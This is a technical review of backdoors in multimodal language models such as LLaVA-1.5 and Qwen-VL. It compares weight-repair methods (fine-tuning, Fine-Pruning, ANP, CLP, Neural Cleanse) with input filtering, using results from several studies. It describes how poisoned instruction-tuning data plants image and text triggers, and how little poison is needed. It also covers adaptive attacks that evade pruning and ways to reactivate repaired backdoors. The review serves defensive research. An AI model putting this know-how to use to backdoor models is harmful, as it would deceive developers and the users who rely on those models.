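# Removing backdoors from multimodal language models, compared with filtering their inputs

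## How a multimodal model acquires a backdoor, and where a defender can act

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it produces output that the attacker chose. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small patch on a photograph could force a chosen label, and later in language models, where a rare word could act as the trigger. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, so the trigger can be in the image, the text, or both.

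Someone who has received such a model and does not fully trust it can, broadly, either repair it or filter its inputs. Repair changes the model's weights so that the backdoor no longer works. Inference-time filtering leaves the weights alone and detects, blocks or alters suspicious inputs query by query. Most repair methods come from work on image classifiers. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, tested several of these methods on three multimodal models and found that they either left much of the backdoor working or badly damaged ordinary performance. Defences designed for multimodal models have mostly been filters.

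### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is still the usual test model in this field, though it is old by current standards. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. Its design is also simple enough to follow step by step.

Suppose a user submits a photograph and asks how many giraffes are in it. The image enters at 336 by 336 pixels. A vision encoder, the pretrained network CLIP ViT-L/14, divides it into a 24-by-24 grid and computes a feature vector for each of the 576 squares, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. These vectors are not in the same space as the language model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text), so a small network, the connector, converts them into vectors the model can use, called visual tokens. In the original LLaVA,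 described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix $W$ that turned image features $Z_v$ into $H_v = W Z_v$, where each resulting vector had the same dimension as a word embedding. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network.

The visual tokens go in front of the question, which typically adds only a few dozen text tokens. So well over nine tenths of the sequence is picture. The language model, Vicuna-7B, passes the whole sequence through 32 layers and writes the answer one token at a time. For an image $I$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it computes

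$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer already written. Newer models vary the plan. The number of visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL depends on the image's resolution, and Qwen3-VL also feeds visual information into intermediate layers of its language model.

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a multimodal language model outputs free text. An attacker can therefore make it produce much more than a wrong label, and the defender has no short list of possible targets to check.

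### How poisoned data plants the backdoor

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the two stages of LLaVA's training. Developers first train the connector on images with captions, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen. In the second stage, instruction tuning, they train the connector and usually some or all of the language model on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. Anyone who adapts the model to their own task does more instruction tuning. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift*, identify instruction tuning as the step that makes multimodal models more vulnerable to backdoors.

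The mechanism needs no special machinery. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the responses in the training data more probable. An attacker adds a small number of examples in which the input carries the trigger and the response is the attacker's. In the notation of *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multimodal models, training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log p(y_c \mid x_c, I_c)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[-\log p(y_b \mid x_b, I_b)\big],$$

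where $c$ marks clean examples and $b$ poisoned ones. The cheapest way to satisfy both terms is to keep the normal behaviour and attach an exception to the trigger. An attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's data has to accept $\lambda = 1$ and the ordinary loss. One who runs the training can change the weighting and add further terms.

Practitioners download public datasets and open models for fine-tuning, so an attacker can upload either a poisoned dataset or a model that already has a backdoor, as Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Wei and colleagues build their threat model on the second case, in which a practitioner gets a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a public hub, a vendor or a collaborator. The practitioner cannot see how the checkpoint was made and does not know the trigger, the attacker's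 aim, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

A defender cannot assume that a backdoor sits in one particular component. *BackdoorVLM* poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B with a patch trigger while tuning different parts of the model, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. For an attack that forced a refusal, the ASR was 99.8% with only the vision encoder tuned, 99.6% with only the language model tuned, and 99.9% with everything tuned. For a subtler attack, meant to make the model call a car a banana, the ASR varied more by component, at 41.4%, 64.0% and 77.1% respectively.

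Yang and colleagues assume a more limited attacker who changes only the connector. They reason that the vision encoder and the language model are public, so comparing them with the released weights would expose any tampering. This check works if the supplier claims to have left those parts unchanged. If the supplier openly fine-tuned the language model, the defender already expects its weights to differ, so a difference isn't evidence of tampering.

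### Triggers and goals

A handful of triggers recur across the tests. Most of the image triggers come from research on classifiers.

| Trigger | Where it sits | What the attacker adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | Image | A small square of random noise, 30 by 30 pixels in these tests |
| Blended | Image | A faint second picture over the whole image, at 10–20% opacity |
| SIG | Image | A faint sinusoidal wave over the whole image |
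| WaNet | Image | A slight, smooth warping of the whole image |
| ISSBA | Image | An invisible signal that a separate network computes afresh for each image |
| Rare word (BadNets-T) | Text | One odd word somewhere in the instruction |
| Sentence (AddSent) | Text | One fixed, harmless-looking sentence |
| Combined (BadNets-MM) | Image and text | The noise patch together with the rare word |

The patch is the most local image trigger and would cover less than 1% of the area of a 336-pixel image. Blended, SIG and WaNet cover the whole image, and ISSBA has no fixed pattern for a defender to look for. Text triggers can be subtler than the table shows. Zhou and colleagues list grammatical constructions, punctuation and whole writing styles, such as mock-Elizabethan English. The two recent repair papers cover only part of this range. Yang and colleagues tested only image triggers, while Wei and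 colleagues used the patch, Blended, SIG, the rare word, the sentence and the combined trigger.

Two further attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, target multimodal models specifically. Both use a patch and need control of the training run, because they alter the loss. TrojVLM inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise fitting description of the image, and an extra loss term keeps the rest of the description faithful. VLOOD, introduced in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, is designed for an attacker who lacks the original training data and has to use examples of a different kind. It adds one loss term to preserve normal behaviour and another to keep the poisoned answers consistent with the image, and it adjusts the balance between them during training. When Yang and colleagues tested a defence against VLOOD, they drew the poisoned examples from the ordinary training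 set, so their results do not cover attacks that use out-of-distribution data.

The attacker chooses the goal separately from the trigger, and two goals are the most common in tests. With inserted content, the model answers properly and adds the attacker's text. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the clean answer is "There are two giraffes visible in the image", and the backdoored model gives the same sentence followed by "Bad model with backdoor injection." With forced refusal, the model returns a stock apology instead of an answer. In four of their six attacks, Yang and colleagues replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase. *BackdoorVLM* also covers attacks that make the model comply with harmful requests, swap one concept for another, or describe a different picture (the Mona Lisa, in the tests).

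### How little poison it takes

*BackdoorVLM* compared 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a poisoning rate of about 1%, or roughly 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. At that rate, a single rare word used as the trigger produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% or 100% on both models, whether the attack forced a refusal or inserted content. Accuracy on ordinary visual question answering (VQA) fell by only about one and a half points.

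Image triggers were much less dependable. The noise patch got 0% on LLaVA for both goals, and 5.2% and 0% on Qwen2.5-VL. SIG did hardly better. Blended reached 97.3% and 93.5% on LLaVA but only 64.3% and 29.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that a model picks up a change over a large area more easily than a small patch. This seems plausible for Blended but does not account for SIG, which also covers the whole image. The paper attributes SIG's failure to robustness against that kind of signal.

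The failures offer a defender little reassurance. At 5% poisoning on LLaVA, the patch's success rate was 99.0% for forced refusal and 98.3% for inserted content, and SIG's was 98.8% and 99.8%. Training for more epochs on the 1% mixture also raised the patch's success on text-based goals. Poisoning rates are hard to compare between papers. Wei and colleagues poisoned at 15% and Yang and colleagues at 10% or more, but their training sets held only 2,000 to 3,000 examples, so usually around 300 were poisoned.

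*BackdoorVLM* trained models on examples that always contained both an image patch and a rare word, then tested each half of this trigger alone. When the backdoor was meant to make LLaVA refuse, the word alone caused a refusal every time and the patch alone never did, so the model had learned a text backdoor and ignored the image. Adding training examples that paired only one half of the trigger with normal answers reduced this reliance on the word but did not eliminate it.

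The visual half of a combined trigger can also be the stronger one. Wei and colleagues ran the same test of each half alone, and for forced refusal on Qwen2.5-VL-7B they found 93.6% with the patch and 16.8% with the word. Their set-up had a higher poisoning rate and a lighter form of fine-tuning, and it is unclear which difference matters. A defender therefore doesn't know in advance which half of a combined trigger works, and a filter that inspects only visual tokens could be checking the wrong one.

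### Measuring attack and damage

To measure ASR for the attack in the giraffe example, a tester might collect 250 images with questions, add the trigger to each, and count the answers that contain the attacker's text. If 245 do, the ASR is 245/250, or 98%. If only 5 do after a repair, the ASR falls to 2%.

Papers define a successful attack differently. *BackdoorVLM* requires the exact refusal string, or an answer that ends in exactly the attacker's phrase. Yang and colleagues accept the phrase anywhere in the answer, regardless of capitalization. Under the exact-match rule, a refusal in slightly different words would count as a failed attack, even though the user still got no answer. Some attack goals also have a success rate well above zero without a backdoor. With no poisoning or trigger, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in *BackdoorVLM*.

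Clean utility is how well the model performs when there is no trigger, and it is usually measured by VQA accuracy and CIDEr. VQA accuracy measures how well the model's answers to questions about images agree with human answers. The common test set, VQAv2, has ten human answers for each question. If eight people answered "2" and two answered "3", a model that answers "2" gets full credit and one that answers "3" gets partial credit.

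CIDEr scores a caption by the words and phrases it shares with human captions. The COCO dataset has five human captions per image. A score can exceed 100 because it is not a percentage. For a photo of giraffes, "Two giraffes standing in a field" would probably score well, while an accurate paragraph about the giraffes, the trees and the light would score worse because the human captions are short.

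This makes CIDEr easy to misread. In *BackdoorVLM*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.6 before fine-tuning and about 138 after fine-tuning on poisoned data, while its VQA accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.7%. The model had not become three times better at describing pictures, and *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr can swing with response format and style. Since many repairs also involve some fine-tuning, a higher CIDEr after a repair is weak evidence that the model has improved.

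### Three points of action

A defender can first act during fine-tuning. If they control the run, they can look for poisoned examples and drop them, for instance by clustering statistics of the model's attention. This suits an organisation that fine-tunes on data it did not collect. It does not help someone who downloads a finished checkpoint, because the backdoor is already in the model and the poisoned data usually stays with the supplier.

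That person can still repair the received weights. Repair requires permission to read and change the weights and the hardware to do so, which rules out models behind an API. Most methods also need a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples. Wei and colleagues use only 100 examples. Yang and colleagues use 64, plus the original public pretrained weights that the supplier started from. If the supplier's account of the starting point is true, subtracting those from the received weights shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, which is a large advantage. A repair happens once and adds no computation to later queries, but it can reduce clean utility, even in a model that never had a backdoor.

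Inference is the last point where a defender can act. Some filters only alter the incoming image, so the defender only needs control over the inputs. Others track or adjust the model's internal attention and need access to it on every query. Filtering avoids retraining but adds a little computation each time the model runs. It also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who later receives the checkpoint without the filter receives a working backdoor.

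## How repair methods for image classifiers work and what they assume

The standard repair methods for image classifiers mostly date from 2018 to 2022. Yang and colleagues later adapted four of them to multimodal models: clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP). Two other methods, Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), were also influential.

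The original experiments used small models. A typical one was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, which sorted the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. LLaVA-1.5-7B has roughly 600 times as many weights. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter outputs a channel, which the repair papers often call a neuron. Pruning a neuron means deleting it, usually by setting its weights to zero.

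### Retraining on clean data

The simplest repair is to carry on training the suspect model on the clean set $D$ with the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Nothing in this objective refers to the backdoor. The hope is that the model forgets it, because training no longer reinforces it.

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested it on three backdoored models. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, but only from 77% to 43.5% for a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% for a traffic-sign detector. Liu et al. attribute the failures to the networks' neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, it outputs zero on every clean input, so the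 gradient for its weights is also zero and fine-tuning does not change them.

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate removes more of the backdoor but also damages the model. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images to remove a Blended backdoor. The attack success rate was still 47.2% at a learning rate of 0.01, and 10.2% at 0.02. Clean accuracy was 94.8% before repair, 92.1% after fine-tuning at 0.01, and 89.0% at 0.02. A defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can measure only the accuracy and can't weigh it against the attack success rate to choose a compromise, as a researcher can.

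Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tried to get more out of the same clean data. In NAD the defender first copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean set. This copy becomes the teacher and stays fixed from then on. The original model, the student, then trains on the same clean set with an extra term that pulls its attention maps towards the teacher's. An attention map here just records where in the image a layer responds most strongly, and has nothing to do with the attention mechanism in language models. For a layer $l$ with channels $F^l_i$, the map is $A(F^l) = \sum_i |F^l_i|^2$, and the student minimises

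$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A(F^l_T)}{\|A(F^l_T)\|_2} - \frac{A(F^l_S)}{\|A(F^l_S)\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $T$ and $S$ mark teacher and student.

With 5% of the clean training data, NAD cut the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 37.4%. NAD also lowered average clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. The method needs a teacher model in which the backdoor is already weaker. Because no image in the clean set contains the trigger, it also assumes that matching the teacher on clean images will change how the student responds to triggered ones. The 7.2% figure is somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

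### Pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor

If fine-tuning fails because it never touches the backdoor neurons, the obvious remedy is to find those neurons and delete them. Fine-Pruning does this by looking for neurons that are quiet on clean data. The defender runs the clean set through the model and records the average activation of each neuron $k$ in the last convolutional layer,

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h_k(x),$$

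where $h_k(x)$ is the neuron's output on image $x$. The defender then deletes neurons in order, quietest first, until clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount, and fine-tunes what remains. On the three models above, this left an ASR of 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points at worst. (The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success, which makes a low ASR harder to reach.)

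The procedure depends on the backdoor having its own neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence, can make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. The attacker trains a clean model, prunes its quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the quiet neurons as decoys for the defender to prune. Against this attack, pruning alone could match its earlier protection of the speech model only by lowering accuracy by 55 points. The full method still worked on speech and faces, with an ASR of 0% for both, because its fine-tuning step could alter the shared neurons.

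ANP looks for fragile neurons instead of quiet ones. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, kept every change within a budget $\epsilon$, and chose the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored models broke down sooner than clean ones, and most of their errors landed on the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a small boost can switch on a dormant backdoor neuron. ANP therefore learns a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 for every neuron:

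$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own factor. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second favours masks that keep the model stable under the worst perturbation. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2, without fine-tuning. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to score, so 500 clean images were enough. The ASR fell below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the other, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.5 points on average.

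Against the patch trigger, a fairly wide range of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ gave good results. Results were more sensitive to the number of steps used to search for the worst perturbation. With one step and $\epsilon = 0.4$, ANP reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.5%. With ten steps, the rate was still 31.3%, because so many neurons looked fragile that ANP could no longer pick out the right ones. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten steps, at 94.3% against 93.4%, so a defender who chose between these settings by clean accuracy would have kept the working backdoor.

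CLP needs no data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a small trigger can only flip the output if some channels amplify small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this: it is the largest possible ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the weights alone give an upper bound,

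$$\|F^{(l)}_k\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \sigma\big(W^{(l)}_k\big)\prod_{i<l}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the values $\sigma(W^{(l)}_k)$. CLP deletes each channel whose value exceeds $\mu + u s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for that layer.

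With $u=3$ on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. CLP assumes that backdoor channels have unusually large norms and useful channels don't. The best $u$ depends on the network. For VGG-16 it was about 9, a value that did not work for the other architectures. An attacker who controls training could presumably also add a penalty on large norms, but none of the seven attacks did so.

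### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, starts at the other end and tries to recover the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, it gives $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$. For each label $y_t$, the defender looks for the smallest trigger that sends clean images to that label:

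$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)\big] + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the trigger it finds still fools the model on more than 99% of the images. If a label has a backdoor, the attacker has already built a shortcut to it, so a trigger no larger than the attacker's should be enough. Other labels should need a much larger change.

The defender repeats the search for every label and checks whether any label's trigger is abnormally small. Each label gets an anomaly index, which is the distance between its trigger size and the median size, divided by $1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$. The MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its trigger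 is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a defender runs the search on a ten-class model with 32-by-32-pixel images and gets these (invented) sizes:

| Label | Smallest trigger (pixels) | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 15 | 50 |
| Cat | 58 | 7 |
| Ship | 60 | 5 |
| Airplane | 62 | 3 |
| Dog | 64 | 1 |
| Bird | 66 | 1 |
| Truck | 67 | 2 |
| Deer | 69 | 4 |
| Automobile | 71 | 6 |
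| Horse | 73 | 8 |

The median size is 65, halfway between the sizes for dog and bird. The sorted distances from the median are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 50, so the MAD is 4.5, and $1.4826 \times 4.5 \approx 6.67$. The index for frog is $50/6.67 \approx 7.5$, far above the threshold. The next highest index is 1.2, for horse. The defender concludes that the attacker's target is "frog" and that the 15-pixel pattern approximates the trigger.

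Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, and the smallest pattern that works for frog covers 55 pixels. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the index is only $10/6.67 \approx 1.5$, so the model passes as clean.

Once Neural Cleanse has reconstructed a trigger, the defender can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). They tested six backdoored models, which all had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Unlearning reduced the ASR to 6.7% or less in all six. In the four models poisoned with a plain white square, the same training without the reconstructed trigger left the ASR above 93%.

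Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to check, and its running time grows with the length of the list. A face recogniser with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, and the largest models took up to 17 days, before Wang and colleagues found a way to stop unpromising searches early. The method also needs the trigger to be compact and only a few labels to be infected. On a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, detection failed once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, or once more than eight labels had backdoors. With that many infected labels, the method could still reconstruct the triggers, but their small size no longer made them stand out.

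The search can also turn up triggers that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse produced a near-perfect trigger for a CIFAR-10 class without a backdoor. The pattern looked like an airplane, and the model labeled it "airplane". In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that existing reconstruction methods also miss planted triggers that aren't fixed patterns of pixels, such as a change in the image's style.

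### How the methods fared on classifiers

Papers often report different results for the same method. Fine-Pruning is a good example because later papers used it as a baseline. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after Fine-Pruning.

| Test | Data and network | Clean images | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small WideResNet | 5% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
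| Wu and Wang | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 5.3% | 65.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1% | 57.4% | 62.2% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the last layer of their network had too few neurons to keep backdoor and normal behaviour separate. That may explain the first row, but it doesn't explain the Blended results in the second and third. Those two tests used the same dataset, architecture and number of clean images, but the remaining ASR was 65% in one and 3% in the other. The tests differed in details such as how strongly the attacker blended the picture and how much the defender pruned.

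The newer methods have the same problem. ANP cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 4% or less for every attack in its own paper, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests it left an ASR of 86.2% when the patch shifted each label to the next one instead of forcing a single label. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, it left 87.0% for WaNet, the warping trigger. In the same paper, NAD kept all seven CIFAR-10 attacks below 11%, but its results on Tiny ImageNet ranged from 0.9% to 95.1%. CLP did well on both datasets, but Zheng and colleagues, who ran these tests, also proposed CLP. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also reports that NAD left a non-negligible ASR and lowered accuracy.

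Flawed testing is part of the problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found inconsistent set-ups, incomplete experiments and bias in the choice of hyperparameters, the settings a defender must choose before running a method. If researchers use the ASR to tune these settings, a method can look much better than it would when a defender uses it.

Backdoors can also be harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. When 10% or more of the data was poisoned, retraining only the final classification layer on clean images brought the ASR below 5%. At 1% and 0.5%, even fine-tuning the whole network only reduced the average ASR from 89.9% to 74.4%, and the ASR for the patch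 was still above 99%.

Their explanation concerns the features, the internal vectors that the final layer turns into a label. At a 10% poisoning rate, the features of triggered images form a separate cluster, and a small change to the final layer can stop it from giving that cluster the attacker's label. At 1%, they are mixed in with those of clean images from the target class, so the final layer cannot reject the triggered images without rejecting clean ones too. Min and colleagues tested this by replacing the final layer with random weights and retraining only the layers below it, which forces the features to change. The average ASR fell to 15.1%, and accuracy fell by nearly three points. Their method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), also starts from a random final layer, but it trains the whole network and adds a penalty that keeps the new final layer from lining up with the old one.

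So an attacker who poisons less of the training data can leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. In their recent tests of multimodal repair, Wei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used poisoning rates of 10% or more, which on this evidence is the easier case for fine-tuning. But training on clean data can fail even at high rates, as Wang and colleagues found with models poisoned at 10% to 20%.

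A low ASR after repair may not last either. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, the same group (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) trained repaired classifiers for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The ASR rose again by an average of about 82 points in models repaired with ANP and about 85 in those repaired with FST. Clean models given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept some trace of it. This is a risk for anyone who repairs a model and later fine-tunes it on other people's data.

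Retraining requires access to the weights, but Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to compute a faint perturbation for each image, and adding it to the triggered input restored the attack.

One repair kept the ASR low even after the retraining attack. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. They found that this moved the weights much further from the backdoored model than the other repairs had, so a little retraining could not move them back. Defenders don't have the real trigger, so the method they propose, Path-Aware Minimization, uses a reconstructed one and works only if the reconstruction succeeds.

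## What these methods did when run on multimodal models

Three studies from 2026 tested methods designed for classifiers on backdoored multimodal models, each to compare them with a new repair method. None of the older methods removed backdoors reliably in any of the studies, but many of the other results conflict. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate of a Blended backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 93% in one study and 0% in another.

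### The three set-ups

Wei and colleagues allowed the backdoor into both the connector and the language model by training the connector together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts a large model with little compute. They tested three models, six attacks and two goals (inserted content and forced refusal), for a total of 36 settings. Half used image triggers and half used text or combined triggers. The average ASR before repair was 98.6%. The defender had 100 clean examples but not the original weights.

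Wei and colleagues used fine-tuning, pruning, Fine-Pruning and quantization as baselines. Pruning zeroed the half of the weights closest to zero, and Fine-Pruning did the same and then fine-tuned the model. Quantization, normally used to save memory, stored each weight in four bits. They also adapted a consistency method from text-only models. It trains the model to avoid abrupt changes in its internal vectors between layers and gives every token equal weight.

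The other two studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*), confined both the backdoor and the repair to the connector. (This Liu is not the first author of *Fine-Pruning*.) Both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on captioning and VQA with the same six attacks, all using image triggers, for a total of 24 settings per study.

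Yang and colleagues gave the baselines plenty of clean data, with 1,000 examples for fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning and 500 for ANP, or 128 on Qwen3-VL to reduce computation. Liu and colleagues used each pruning method's rule to choose channels, but reset those channels to the original weights instead of deleting them.

The table gives a selection of results. Clean utility is VQA accuracy in percent or, where marked, CIDEr.

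| Study | Model and test | Trigger | Repair | ASR before → after (%) | Clean utility before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, inserted content | Rare word | Fine-tuning | 100 → 100 | 70.3 → 71.7 |
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, inserted content | Patch | Fine-Pruning | 90.8 → 0 | 71.6 → 72.7 |
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, forced refusal | Patch | Fine-Pruning | 100 → 88.4 | 70.9 → 72.5 |
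| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, forced refusal | Blended | Pruning half the weights | 100 → 0 | 78.5 → 70.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, captioning | Patch | Fine-tuning | 99.4 → 98.4 | 121.5 → 134.6 (CIDEr) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, VQA | Blended | Fine-tuning | 97.5 → 0.2 | 83.6 → 8.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, captioning | Patch | ANP | 99.8 → 99.8 | 70.9 → 71.1 (CIDEr) |
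| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, captioning | Patch | CLP, channels deleted | 99.4 → 59.8 | 121.5 → 115.8 (CIDEr) |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, captioning | Patch | CLP's choice, channels reset | 99.4 → 0.1 | 120.7 → 122.1 (CIDEr) |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, captioning | Patch | Random channels reset | 99.4 → 0.7 | 120.7 → 122.0 (CIDEr) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, captioning | Patch | Random channels reset | 99.3 → 53.5 | 128.4 → 128.3 (CIDEr) |

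### Fine-tuning

In Wei and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning left an average ASR of 72.7% for image triggers and 99.8% for text and combined triggers. The nine image-trigger settings averaged 56% when the attacker's goal was inserted content and 90% when it was forced refusal. This difference was extreme for the patch on LLaVA, where fine-tuning left 9.2% for inserted content and 98.8% for refusal. Image-trigger ASR also varied by model, averaging 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, where fine-tuning had almost no effect, and 53% on Qwen2-VL.

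A shortage of clean data does not explain these failures. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on ten times as many clean examples, and the attack success rate on LLaVA captioning stayed above 83% for five of the six attacks, while CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, rose for all six.

Yang and colleagues used the same recipe for VQA on Qwen3-VL and got nearly the opposite result. Fine-tuning cut the ASR to 7.2% or less for five of the six attacks, but VQA accuracy in those five models fell by 18 to 75 points. The model poisoned with Blended dropped from 83.56% to 8.66%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning overwrote what the connector had learned in general, rather than the backdoor specifically. The sixth model, poisoned with VLOOD, kept its accuracy, but its backdoor also survived, with an ASR of 94%. Fine-tuning classifiers at a higher learning rate showed the same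 trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy, but accuracy fell by only a few points.

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern. On captioning, fine-tuning removed the Blended, WaNet and ISSBA backdoors from both models almost completely, with an ASR of at most 1.8%, and barely changed CIDEr. The patch, TrojVLM and VLOOD backdoors all survived with an ASR above 91%. Those three attacks use a local patch as the trigger, while the other three alter the whole image, but this difference did not predict the results of other tests. When Yang and colleagues tested captioning on LLaVA, Blended and WaNet survived with an ASR above 93%, and fine-tuning weakened VLOOD the most. When Liu and colleagues tested VQA on Qwen3-VL, five of the six backdoors survived with an ASR of about 90% or more, including Blended and ISSBA. The sixth, WaNet, fell to 0%, but VQA accuracy also fell,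 from 80.4% to 0.2%.

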